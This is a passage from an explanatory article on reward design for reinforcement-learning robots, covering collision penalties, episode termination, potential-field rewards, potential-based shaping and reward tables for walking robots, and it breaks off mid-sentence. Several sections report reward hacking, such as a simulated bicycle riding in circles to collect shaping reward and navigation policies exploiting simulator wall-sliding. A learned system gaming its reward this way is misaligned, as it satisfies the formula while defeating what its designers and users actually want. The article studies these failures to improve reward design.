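# Reward specification versus emergent behaviour in learned robot control

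## What does a robot trained by reinforcement learning get told?

In reinforcement learning, a robot's controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a scoring rule returns a number after each one. A learning algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total score. Roboticists use the method for walking machines, drones, robot hands and wheeled robots that navigate buildings. They write the scoring rule and build the simulated world, but the controller learns the movements through training.

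Most robots also have to avoid hitting things, and a designer can train them to do so in two ways. One is to include a penalty for collisions in the score. The other is to score only an outcome, such as reaching a goal quickly, in a setting where collisions get in the way of that outcome. Either method can produce a robot that drives round a pillar, but the designer has to specify different things for each, and they fail under different conditions.

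### States, rewards and the return

At each time step the robot is in some *state* and takes an *action*. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a docking robot, whose state is its distance from the docking station and its velocity, and whose action is an acceleration command between two limits. A real robot rarely has access to its full state, so it chooses actions from observations such as camera images, joint angles or a distance scan. The function from observations to actions is called the *policy*, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network.

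The *reward function* gives the robot a number at each step of training. For the docking robot, Lee's reward is the negative of a weighted sum of squared distance, squared velocity and squared acceleration. Physics does not determine those weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, states, "The reward is part of the model, not a fact of nature." A badly chosen reward yields unwanted behaviour in the robot, even though that behaviour is optimal under the formula.

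Training does not maximise the reward at any single step. It maximises the expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $T$ is the step at which the episode ends. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight at $\gamma = 0.99$, but less than 0.01 per cent at $\gamma = 0.9$. An episode can end because the robot reaches the goal, because time runs out, or because the designer wrote a *termination* rule, such as one that stops the episode when the robot falls over.

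The reward function shapes the policy during training. A deployed robot normally carries only the policy, so no collision penalty corrects its behaviour during operation.

### Two ways round a pillar

A *hand-designed reward* has terms and weights that a person chose, often one term per desired or undesired behaviour. A *task-level objective* scores only the outcome. It is usually a *sparse* reward, meaning that the robot gets feedback only at rare events and may get none early in training. Designers therefore add *shaping* rewards, such as a small reward for each step of progress towards the goal, which make the feedback *dense*. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, call the reward without these additions the true objective, which is what the designer actually wants to optimise.

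*Emergent behaviour*, in the strict sense, is behaviour that no reward term measures but that the policy learns because it raises the return. Checking that no term measures it requires reading the reward function line by line. If any term measures contact or clearance from obstacles, obstacle avoidance is not emergent. The definition also excludes behaviour that occurs by luck. A robot that misses a pillar only because its route never ran near it has not learned to avoid obstacles.

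Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 per step, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The direct path takes 10 steps and scrapes a pillar, while a detour takes 12 steps and touches nothing.

| Path | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 12 | 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 |
| Direct, scraping costs no time | 10 | 10 − 1.0 = 9.0 |
| Direct, contact stalls the robot for 5 steps | 15 | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 |
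| Direct, collision penalty of 0.5 | 10 | 10 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 8.5 |

If scraping the pillar doesn't lower the reward, the direct path scores higher and training produces a robot that scrapes the pillar every time. The detour takes two extra steps, which lowers the reward by 0.2, so contact has to lower it by more than that for the detour to be better. A stall of 5 steps does this, and so does a penalty of 0.5. Whether the loss comes from a stall or a penalty makes no difference to the optimisation. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot would still scrape the pillar.

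Avoidance is emergent when it results from the stall but not when it results from the penalty, even though the direct path has the same return in both cases and the robot takes the same detour. The two cases would differ if the pillar were replaced by an obstacle that gives way without slowing the robot. The penalty would still apply, because it covers any contact the simulator detects, but with no stall and no penalty the direct path's return would go back to 9.0.

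Something close to the free scrape has happened in practice. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine navigation policies in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, and tested them in Habitat and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a lab room with cardboard obstacles. By default, a robot that drove into a wall in Habitat slid along it and kept moving. Policies could exploit this to cut corners and take shorter paths than any route through open floor. The LoCoBot's bump sensors stop it on contact. With sliding on, nearly all nine policies reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. With sliding off in the test simulator, the correlation was 0.844.

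Kadian and colleagues write that policies relying on the slide fail disastrously on a real robot, but their average results are less extreme. On a measure of path efficiency where 1 is perfect, the three policies trained with sliding on scored 0.58 to 0.64 on the LoCoBot, and the six trained with it off scored 0.33 to 0.74. Those six had also trained with simulated motor noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Kadian and colleagues do show that one default setting in the simulator's contact physics determined whether hitting a wall hindered the simulated robot.

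### What else sets the price of a collision

The strict definition of emergence depends only on the reward function. A designer could delete the collision penalty, put an equivalent rule elsewhere in the training setup, and truthfully report that no reward term involves collisions. It therefore matters how many other parts of the setup could contain such a rule.

Park and colleagues measured how much training depends on the designers' choices. They took three standard simulated tasks (a humanoid, a robot hand holding an object, and a four-legged robot called Anymal) and removed the choices one at a time. They then scored every resulting policy in an environment with none of those choices. The humanoid scored 7,554 when trained with all of them. Its score fell to 5,237 when a sparse reward replaced the shaped one, to 705 without the rule that ended the episode when its torso dropped too low,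 and to 0 when it received the raw simulator state instead of selected observations. For the humanoid, the termination rule mattered more than the reward shaping.

The pattern doesn't hold for Anymal, which did about as well without early termination (−43) as with it (−45), although the text of the paper reports a significant improvement on all three tasks. These scores measure how well the robots learned their tasks, not how safely they moved.

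**Termination.** Ending an episode at a crash removes all the reward the robot would have received afterwards. If a scrape at step 5 ends the episode in the pillar example, the direct path returns −0.5 and the detour returns 8.8, a far larger gap than a penalty of ordinary size would create. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded motions, ends an episode when a body part such as the head or torso touches the ground. The character receives zero reward from then on, which the paper describes as another means of shaping the reward. The rule also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor. An episode can also end without a crash. *DeVI* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid to handle objects by imitating synthetic video, ends an episode when the body, fingertips or object drift too far from the reference.

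Ending an episode when the robot crashes penalizes the crash only if the rewards it cuts off are positive. DeepMimic's imitation rewards are all positive, so ending an episode early lowers the return. In the pillar example, the robot receives a reward of −0.1 at every step until it finds the goal. Early in training, a robot that wanders for 200 steps without finding the goal gets a return of −20, while one that crashes at step 5 gets −0.5. Until the robot can reach the goal, it therefore gets a higher return by crashing immediately.

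Designers address this problem by rewarding the robot for staying in the episode. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) includes a survival reward to keep the character from learning to end episodes early at the beginning of training. The robot's behaviour is sensitive to the size of this reward. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. It learned to walk with a bonus of 1, tended to fall forward with 0, and balanced on the spot with 5, never taking a step.

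Time limits raise a related problem. When an episode ends, the learning algorithm normally sets the value of future reward to zero, which makes sense after a fall but much less sense when the time limit is reached. Reda and colleagues included the expected reward beyond the time limit, and learning improved significantly, most of all for the two simulated bodies that usually lasted until the limit.

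**Episode limits.** A designer can also allow a limited number of collisions. Kadian and colleagues limited each run to 40 collisions to protect the physical robot. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) kept that limit, counted any episode that exceeded it as a failure, and left sliding off.

The states in which episodes begin determine which situations the robot can learn from. If no episode brings it near a pillar, it learns nothing about pillars from even a large collision penalty. Reda and colleagues trained one walker from nearly identical starting poses, then tested it from poses spread over 30 per cent of its joint range. It scored 644, while a walker trained on that wider spread scored 2,359.

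Start states can also convey information from a demonstration. DeepMimic starts episodes at random points in the recorded motion, so a character learning a backflip sometimes starts in mid-air and experiences the landing before it can jump. The paper treats this as an additional way to get information from the recording, separate from the reward.

**Observations and actions.** If a pillar moves between episodes and the robot's sensors can't detect it, no reward will teach the robot to steer round it. Designers usually put a low-level controller between the policy and the motors, which Park and colleagues describe as restricting the policy to a subset of the possible motor commands. The controller can determine in advance whether a limb yields or resists when pushed. A speed cap similarly limits how hard the robot can hit anything, whatever the reward function contains.

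**Other agents.** When a car trains among other cars, the value of cutting in depends on whether the others brake. In *self-play*, where a policy trains against or among copies of itself, that value changes as the copies learn.

Lee calls the discount factor part of the objective, and the pillar example supports this. If $\gamma$ is set to 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the direct path returns about 3.2 before any penalty for contact and the detour about 2.4, because the detour's reward of 10 arrives two steps later and is discounted more. The detour now lowers the return by 0.8, up from 0.2. A collision penalty of 0.5 no longer outweighs that difference, so the robot goes back to scraping the pillar. The 5-step stall still works because it also delays the goal reward, which reduces the direct path's return to about 1.5, below the detour's. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the detour lowers the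 return by about 0.36, so the penalty of 0.5 is enough again. A designer who tuned the penalty at one discount factor and then changed the discount factor to speed up learning could lose the avoidance behaviour without changing the reward function.

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, brings discounting and termination under one formula by giving every transition its own discount:

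$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} R_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2} R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Termination is then a transition whose discount is zero, since everything after it is multiplied by zero. White demonstrates the effect with three runs of a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination, all using the same reward function. The taxi receives a reward of −1 for most steps and an extra penalty for turning, which doubles once the passenger is aboard. With a discount of 0.1 at pickup, the taxi approaches the passenger from a direction that suits the onward journey, for a total of −7.7. With a discount of zero at pickup, the onward journey has no influence on the approach, and the taxi has to make more of the heavily penalised turns afterwards, for a total of −8. In the third run, White applies the zero discount to being at the platform with the passenger aboard, instead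 of to the pickup itself. The taxi stays around the platform indefinitely and never delivers the passenger, because each return there cancels the penalties still ahead.

### A scale with few systems at the ends

The two approaches are the ends of a scale. At one end, the reward function has a term for every behaviour the designer cares about. At the other, it rewards only the outcome, and the rest of the behaviour depends on physics and the other agents. Most real systems mix the two. The standard simulated walkers that Reda and colleagues studied are rewarded for moving forward and staying up, and penalised for effort, unnecessary collisions and straining their joints. In several of them, a fall also ends the episode. The bipedal character's reward combines imitation, smoothness and survival, while the rule against its head striking its torso is part of the termination condition. One robot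 can therefore have a gait that its designers specified in detail, a collision rule that they placed outside the reward, and other habits that nobody specified, so whether a behaviour emerged has to be judged case by case.

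## How is collision avoidance written into a reward by hand?

The collision penalty is one of the older tools in robot learning. Prescott and Mayhew (1991), in *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a vehicle with a primitive range sensor and trained it to minimise negative reinforcement from collisions. It learned smooth, collision-free paths by exploring and adjusting its responses to the sensor readings. Designers still penalise collisions, but they now have several forms of penalty to choose from, each with at least one number that somebody has to pick.

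### The usual forms

The simplest form is a fixed cost for contact:

$$r_{\text{coll}} = -\lambda_c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{contact}]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\text{contact}]$ is 1 at any step when the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used weights of 0.1 and 0.5 for robots that search for objects indoors.

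A designer can also make the cost depend on how hard the robot hits. For an arm that has to press a button set in a box, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, used

$$r_{\text{coll}} = -0.2\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{F_{\max}}{20}\right)$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the largest force from contact with any part of the box except the button. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A force of 20 costs 0.15 and a force of 60 costs 0.199, so past a certain point a harder blow costs almost nothing extra. The printed weight can also overstate the penalty. In a maze task from the same work, touching an obstacle nominally costs 100, but Braun and colleagues clip the reward for each step to between −1 and 2, so a collision can't lower it by more than 3.

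Neither formula gives the robot any feedback until it touches something. A penalty on distance does. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, used

$$r_{\text{dist}} = -\lambda_s\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}}-d}{d_{\text{safe}}}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } 0 \le d < d_{\text{safe}}$$

and zero further out, where $d$ is the clearance between the robot and the obstacle's surface. With Hao's values of 80 mm for $d_{\text{safe}}$ and 1.5 for $\lambda_s$, a step at 40 mm costs 0.375 and a step at the surface costs 1.5.

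Hao calls this an artificial potential field, a term from motion planning. The planner treats each obstacle as a hill and the goal as a valley, and the robot moves downhill. Engineers have used the idea since the 1980s without any learning, typically with a repulsive force such as

$$F = K\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{d_0}\right)\frac{1}{d^2} \quad \text{for } 0 < d < d_0$$

which grows without limit as the clearance shrinks to zero. A planner applies this force directly to the robot's motion, so it needs the obstacle's position at run time. In a reward, the field matters only during training, when the robot loses an amount set by the height of the hill where it stands.

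The last common form is a terminal penalty, a large one-off cost when a crash or fall ends the episode:

$$r_{\text{term}} = w_{\text{term}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]$$

*Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists a weight of −200 for a fall for two humanoid robots, the Unitree H1 and G1. These robots receive a reward of 1 for each 0.02-second step in which they follow the commanded walking speed perfectly, so before discounting, the penalty for a fall cancels the reward from four seconds of perfect speed tracking. A fall also ends the episode, so the robot loses any reward it would have received afterwards.

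### Too small, too large

In the pillar example, any penalty above 0.2 produced the detour, and a penalty of 1,000 would have worked just as well. But that calculation compares finished paths. A robot in training first has to find the good path, and the penalty affects which paths it tries.

In an early test of a hand-written collision-avoidance reward, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (*OptLayer*, 2017) trained a simulated planar arm with two 10 cm links to reach a target without touching a ball-shaped obstacle. At every step the arm lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target, and within 3 cm of the target it earned a bonus of 2. A collision ended the episode. They tried four collision penalties, with three training runs of 15,000 episodes for each.

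With a collision penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. It moved quickly toward the target and sometimes hit the obstacle, which started a new episode. When a target was out of reach, a collision also ended the episode before further steps could lose more reward. With a penalty of 1,000, the arm collided less often, but it stayed near its starting pose and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 both worked and gave similar total rewards, but 200 led to half as many collisions, a difference the reward curves alone would not have shown.

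Even with the better settings, there were many collisions during training, which is a problem on a real arm. Pham and colleagues addressed this by replacing each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which makes safety a constraint on the policy.

Braun and colleagues give a sharper example of penalties at the upper end of the range. Their arm has to touch a button but is penalised for hitting the surface right next to it. They raised the collision penalties well above the default and trained sets of policies with two methods. An existing method, Domino, explores by making small variations to what the policy already does. Its policies stopped interacting with the button entirely, and their returns fell to near zero. Braun and colleagues' own method first searches over whole arm movements, then starts the policies off from the best ones. Its returns also fell, but every policy still pressed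 the button.

So under the raised penalty, pressing the button still earned more reward than staying away. Domino's policies didn't learn this because the arm hit the box in early attempts and lost reward, so they learned to keep it away before they had learned how much reward the button gave. The same thing can happen at the default weight. When Braun and colleagues added random noise to the policy's parameters to explore, the arm hit the box so often that the final policies tended to leave the button alone, even though the penalty had not been raised. The right weight therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

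One remedy is to start the penalty partway through training. Wang and colleagues trained navigation policies in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, and counted a run as a success only if the robot found its target object without a single collision. With no collision penalty, a policy succeeded in 60.0 per cent of test episodes. A penalty of 0.1 from the start of training raised that to 61.2 per cent, which is within the spread between runs. A penalty of 0.5 that began after the first million of three million episodes raised it to 63.3 per cent. The two penalties also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The best result, 65.3 per cent, came from combining the late penalty with a separate network that predicted whether a step forward would cause a collision.

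The gaps were wider on a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, over 15 runs in cluttered rooms. The policy with no penalty succeeded in none, the policy with a penalty from the start in 1, the policy with a late penalty in 4, and the full system in 12. Much of the increase from 4 to 12 may come from better sensing, because on the real robot Wang and colleagues took the collision signal from a laser scanner instead of the camera.

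### Why a larger penalty left so little margin

A robot that has learned to avoid contact may still pass very close to things. In a November 2026 study, Hao asked whether a designer can get a safety margin by penalizing contact more heavily.

Hao simulated a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm, that had to move its hand to a goal past two upright pillars. At least one pillar blocked the straight line from the start to each goal. The policy received the hand's position and velocity and the goal's location, but nothing about the pillars. Each pillar drifted at random by up to 15 mm either way, but its average position never changed, so the policy could still learn roughly where it stood. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm in training. In testing, Hao increased the radius in steps to 55 mm, which the policy could not detect.

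The reward for each step was

$$r = -d_{\text{goal}} + 5\,\mathbf{1}[\text{goal}] + p - 0.03\,\sigma - 1.5\,\Phi - 2H - 0.2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{contact}] - 0.05$$

Here $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance to the goal, $p$ is the progress made towards it during the step, $\sigma$ measures abrupt changes in commanded speed, and $\Phi$ is the potential field, summed over both pillars. $H$ is a penalty for going over the top, which never applied because no arm took that route. The final 0.05 is a penalty for each step. In the simulator, the hand could pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for every step spent inside. Hao chose this design after trial runs in which collisions ended the episode, because the policies without the field collided every time in those runs.

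Hao trained 30 policies with the field and 30 without it, each from a different random seed. To test whether a larger contact penalty could replace the field, Hao removed the field, raised the penalty from 0.2 to 5 and to 10, and trained ten seeds at each value. In the table, a safe success means that the hand reached the goal without entering a pillar.

| Reward | Contact penalty | Mean clearance in training set-up | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | 40 mm | 55 mm | Seeds with at least 50% safe success at 55 mm |
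|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No field | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| No field | 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| No field | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Field | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

At the size used in training, all four rewards look about equally good. The differences appear only when the pillars grow.

With a penalty of 5, a single step inside a pillar cancels the whole bonus for reaching the goal. The penalty still did not change the clearance, because a contact penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar. A path 1 mm from the surface and a path 50 mm from it incur the same contact penalty, and the closer one is shorter, so it loses less to the per-step penalty. Raising the contact penalty makes entering the pillar worse but does not change how those two paths compare.

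The field does separate them, because the penalty falls with every millimetre of clearance until the hand is 80 mm away. The total penalty for a step inside a pillar is also smaller, at about 1.7 with the field compared with 5 or 10 with the raised penalties. At a clearance of 51 mm, the field alone subtracts 0.2 per step, as much as Hao's default penalty for a collision.

The penalty of 10 cut collisions at the training size from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent of episodes, and three of its ten seeds kept more than 20 mm of clearance. The drift of the pillars probably explains this. A pillar sometimes moves into a path that skims its surface, so the expected penalty rises a little just outside the surface, and a large enough penalty makes that rise matter. But the effect varied greatly between seeds, and Hao tested only those two values at length, with one learning algorithm. A larger penalty might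 do better still, or it might outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

Hao also checked whether the arms without the field collided simply because they lacked information. Arms that could observe the positions and sizes of the pillars still collided in 83.1 per cent of episodes at 55 mm, no significant improvement on the 90.4 per cent for arms that couldn't. Arms with both the field and the observations collided in 1.2 per cent. Hao suggests that at 0.2 per step a detour didn't increase the total reward, however well the arm could sense the pillars, but did not test this. Two other learning algorithms gave the same pattern, although with each, two of the twenty policies trained with the field never learned to reach the goal reliably.

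With the margin, paths were about 19 per cent longer, and 5.7 per cent of episodes at the training size ended without the hand reaching the goal. The policy can't detect a wider pillar, so it follows the same path. Its clearance therefore fell from 47.9 mm at the training size to 22.9 mm at the largest, where 5.3 per cent of episodes included a collision. A conventional potential-field planner that read the pillars' positions and sizes never collided and reached 90 per cent of goals at every size, but its paths were more than twice as long.

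The field's weight still has to be tuned. Halving it to 0.75 cut the clearance to 25 mm and the safe success rate at 55 mm to 51.8 per cent. Doubling it to 3 widened the clearance to 68 mm, but three of ten policies failed to learn to reach the goal, much like Pham and colleagues' arm that stayed at its starting pose. Hao compared the field with larger penalties but did not test another obvious option, varying the pillars' size during training. That would have removed the surprise that the test depends on, and it might have produced a margin without any field.

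### A reward table for a walking robot

An arm that reaches past two pillars needs eight reward terms. Walking robots usually need more, and most of them have nothing to do with obstacles. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to walk and handle objects with an arm on its back, even after one of its leg motors fails. They publish every term and weight. These are the seventeen for walking:

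| What the term measures | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded walking speed | +1.0 | The task itself |
| Match to the commanded turning rate | +0.5 | The task itself |
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | −0.02 | Less bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rates of the body, squared | −0.001 | Less rocking |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.0001 | Lower motor load |
| Joint speeds, squared | −0.0001 | Slower joint motion |
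| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 | Smoother joint motion |
| Change in action from one step to the next, squared | −0.01 | Smoother commands |
| Power in the leg joints, squared | −0.00004 | Energy saving |
| Jerk in the target joint positions | −0.1 | Smoother commands |
| Distance of the feet from planned footholds, squared | −10 | Stable stepping |
| Error in the height of the swinging feet, squared | −30 | Feet that clear the ground |
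| Foot force above a limit, squared | +4.0 | Softer footfalls |
| Speed of feet that are on the ground, squared | +4.0 | Feet that stay planted |
| Number of body parts in unwanted contact | −5.0 | No collisions |
| Tilt of the body away from the commanded posture, squared | −5.0 | Balance |
| Horizontal slip of feet on the ground, squared | −0.04 | Grip |

The weights on the foot-force and foot-speed terms can't be right as printed. Zhong and colleagues say these terms are meant to limit impacts and foot motion, but a weight of +4.0 would reward the robot for stamping and dragging its feet. Presumably the code has a minus sign that the table lacks.

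The weights are a poor guide to the importance of each term because they multiply quantities in different units. If all four feet swing 5 cm too low, the height penalty is 30 × 4 × 0.05², or 0.3. If each of the twelve leg joints applies 20 newton-metres, the torque penalty is 0.0001 × 12 × 20², or 0.48. The torque penalty is larger even though its weight is 300,000 times smaller.

Most terms in the table concern safety if safety includes staying upright and sparing the motors, but only one penalises hitting things. It subtracts 5 for each body part in unwanted contact, which equals the reward for five steps of perfect speed tracking. The robot can't learn from this penalty to walk round a chair, because the leg policy receives joint angles, joint speeds, body tilt and commands, but no camera image or distance scan. It can learn to keep its knees and belly off the ground as it moves.

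When the arm starts to move, Zhong and colleagues add a reward for bringing the gripper to its commanded pose and penalties for unsafe tilting, large hip actions, abrupt changes in the planned body posture, posture plans beyond a set limit, and power in the arm joints. They also have to lower the speed reward from 1.0 to 0.7 and the turning reward from 0.5 to 0.25, and double the tilt penalty to 10, because a robot that leans to reach something can't also hold its body and speed as strictly as before.

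The last two terms deal with broken motors. One penalises fast motion in a failed joint, and the other rewards the robot for bringing the healthy leg of the affected pair towards its midline. Zhong and colleagues write that the robot learns fault tolerance from randomly injected failures, and that these terms give only weak guidance. But the second term measures where the healthy foot stands, so that stance is not emergent under the strict definition.

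That makes twenty-five terms, partly because a commanded speed leaves nearly everything about a gait open, and designers add a penalty for each unwanted way of moving. The number of terms also rises with the number of joints. Sabatini and colleagues trained seven robots on the same task, walking at a commanded velocity over rough ground. Their four-legged robots have eight or nine reward weights, the H1 humanoid has thirteen, and the G1 has eighteen, because the G1's table sets separate weights for its hips, knees, ankles, arms, fingers and torso. Even so, they report that the G1 didn't always move naturally when its reward was high.

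Nobody can tune such a table exhaustively, because three candidate values for each of twenty-five weights would give more than 800 billion combinations. It's also hard to tell which terms matter. Zhong and colleagues tested their system by removing two of its software modules in turn, but they did not change the reward.

### Fewer terms, and where the rest went

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, argue that most of the terms in a typical humanoid reward are unnecessary. They say these rewards usually have more than twenty terms, which makes tuning difficult and training brittle. They added a term only when training needed it, and used fewer than ten. With this reward, they trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, and then ran the policies on the physical robots.

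The reward still contains:

- rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate;
- a term that guides how high the swinging foot rises;
- a penalty for joint positions far from a default pose;
- penalties that keep the feet parallel and stop them from crossing;
- a reward for every step in which the robot has not fallen;
- penalties for leaning away from upright;
- a penalty for abrupt changes in action.

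Seo and colleagues call the speed and turning rewards the main driver of "emergent locomotion". However, separate reward terms specify much of the resulting gait, including the upright torso, lifted feet and uncrossed legs.

None of the listed reward terms measures collisions. Seo and colleagues end the episode when the torso or any other part except the feet touches the ground. Much of this rule's effect comes from the reward for staying up, which the robot stops receiving when the episode ends. Zhong and colleagues instead penalize each unwanted contact. Both robots learn to keep their bodies off the floor.

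Other parts of the set-up also shape behaviour that might otherwise have needed more reward terms. Seo and colleagues limit each joint's actions to suit its physical range. They add mirrored copies of the training data, which encourages a symmetrical walk. They command the robot to stand still a fifth of the time, so it learns to stand. They vary friction, mass and motor response at random, and they push the robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 in the hardest setting, so a gait with poor balance soon ends in a fall. They also start the penalties small and increase them as the robot stays up for longer. Wang and colleagues' late collision penalty similarly lets the robot learn the task before it is fully penalised for its mistakes.

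Sabatini and colleagues class even the short list as reward engineering for a specific task. They reused existing reward tables unchanged for all seven of their robots, and those tables also differ in how they treat collisions. The two four-legged ANYmal robots lose 1 for each unwanted contact, and the two humanoids lose 200 for a fall. The three four-legged Unitree robots have eight reward terms and no penalty for contact or falling, although on rough ground a single misstep can still end the episode.

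## How do hand-designed rewards go wrong?

A hand-designed reward can fail even when training goes well, because the behaviour that scores best may be one the designer did not want. This is usually called *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to both terms because they imply that the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

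### Paying for motion instead of arrival

In the standard example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal, so they added a shaping reward for driving towards it, but no penalty for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it received reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. Circling was also easy to learn because a bicycle is very stable when it rides in a circle of the right size.

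The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last one into the goal, which gives 100. Riding straight to the goal from the left end therefore earns 97. If every step to the right before the last one earns an extra 3, a step right gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so rolling forward and back earns 1 per round trip. The direct ride then earns 106, but a bicycle that makes 50 round trips first earns 156. Without discounting, the total can grow without limit, so the bicycle earns the most by never reaching the goal.

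The repair in this case is to subtract 3 for every step to the left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general version. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds a shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

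$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

This is a telescoping sum. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it, and the same cancellation happens at every state in between, so only the starting and final potential terms remain. The robot's actions can't change the starting potential. If the final potential is zero, or is the same for every way the episode can end at that step, the shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

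Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. The shaping rewards then add up to 9 on every route from the left end to the goal. The direct ride still returns 106, but a ride that includes a round trip returns 104, because the round trip lowers the return by 2, as it did without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the wrong policy optimal in some task unless the designer knows more about how the task works. Other shaping rewards therefore lack a general guarantee, but they aren't necessarily harmful.

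The ideal potential for each state is the return that the best policy would get from it. A designer who knew those returns would not need to train the robot, but a rough estimate is enough. In one of the test problems that Klassen describes, a robot on a grid gets a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away gets −10. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates include the potential.

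*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions for this guarantee. The most important one for collisions concerns the end of the episode. Suppose the potential rises by 1 for every metre towards the goal, there is no discounting, and a crash ends the episode. A robot that moves 8 metres towards the goal and then crashes collects 8 more in shaping reward than one that stays put. The usual fix is to set the potential of every final state to zero, so that the crash subtracts the 8.

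Another condition is that the potential stays fixed. Some designers change it during training, and the argument still holds if each step uses the potential at the time the robot left one state and the potential at the time it reached the next. The argument fails if the algorithm stores old experience and later recomputes only the potential for the state the robot reached. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. It concerns which policy is best, and a neural network trained for a limited time may not find that policy with or without shaping.

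Potential-based shaping never changes the best policy, so it can't create a safety margin. A designer who wants clearance has to make it part of the objective. Hao's field around the pillars worked because it penalised the arm at every step based on its position. If Hao had rewarded only changes in the field, the arm would have lost reward as it approached a pillar and regained it as it left, so the short path skimming the pillar's surface would have remained optimal.

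In practice, designers have often ignored the theorem. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They judged that 13 used shaping, with terms for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles, not changing lanes or steering straight. Each of these is a hint about how to drive well, and each is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe in Ng's sense, though one did report that its racing cars took poor lines because they always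 tried to stay in the middle of the track.

### The price of a crash

A reward with no shaping can still weigh progress against collisions wrongly. Knox and colleagues checked this with two imaginary drives, one in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Anyone would choose the second. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

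Getting that order right is a low bar, so they also asked how often a car could crash before its reward function scored driving below staying parked. Let $G$ be the return of a drive and $p$ the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and parking are equally good when

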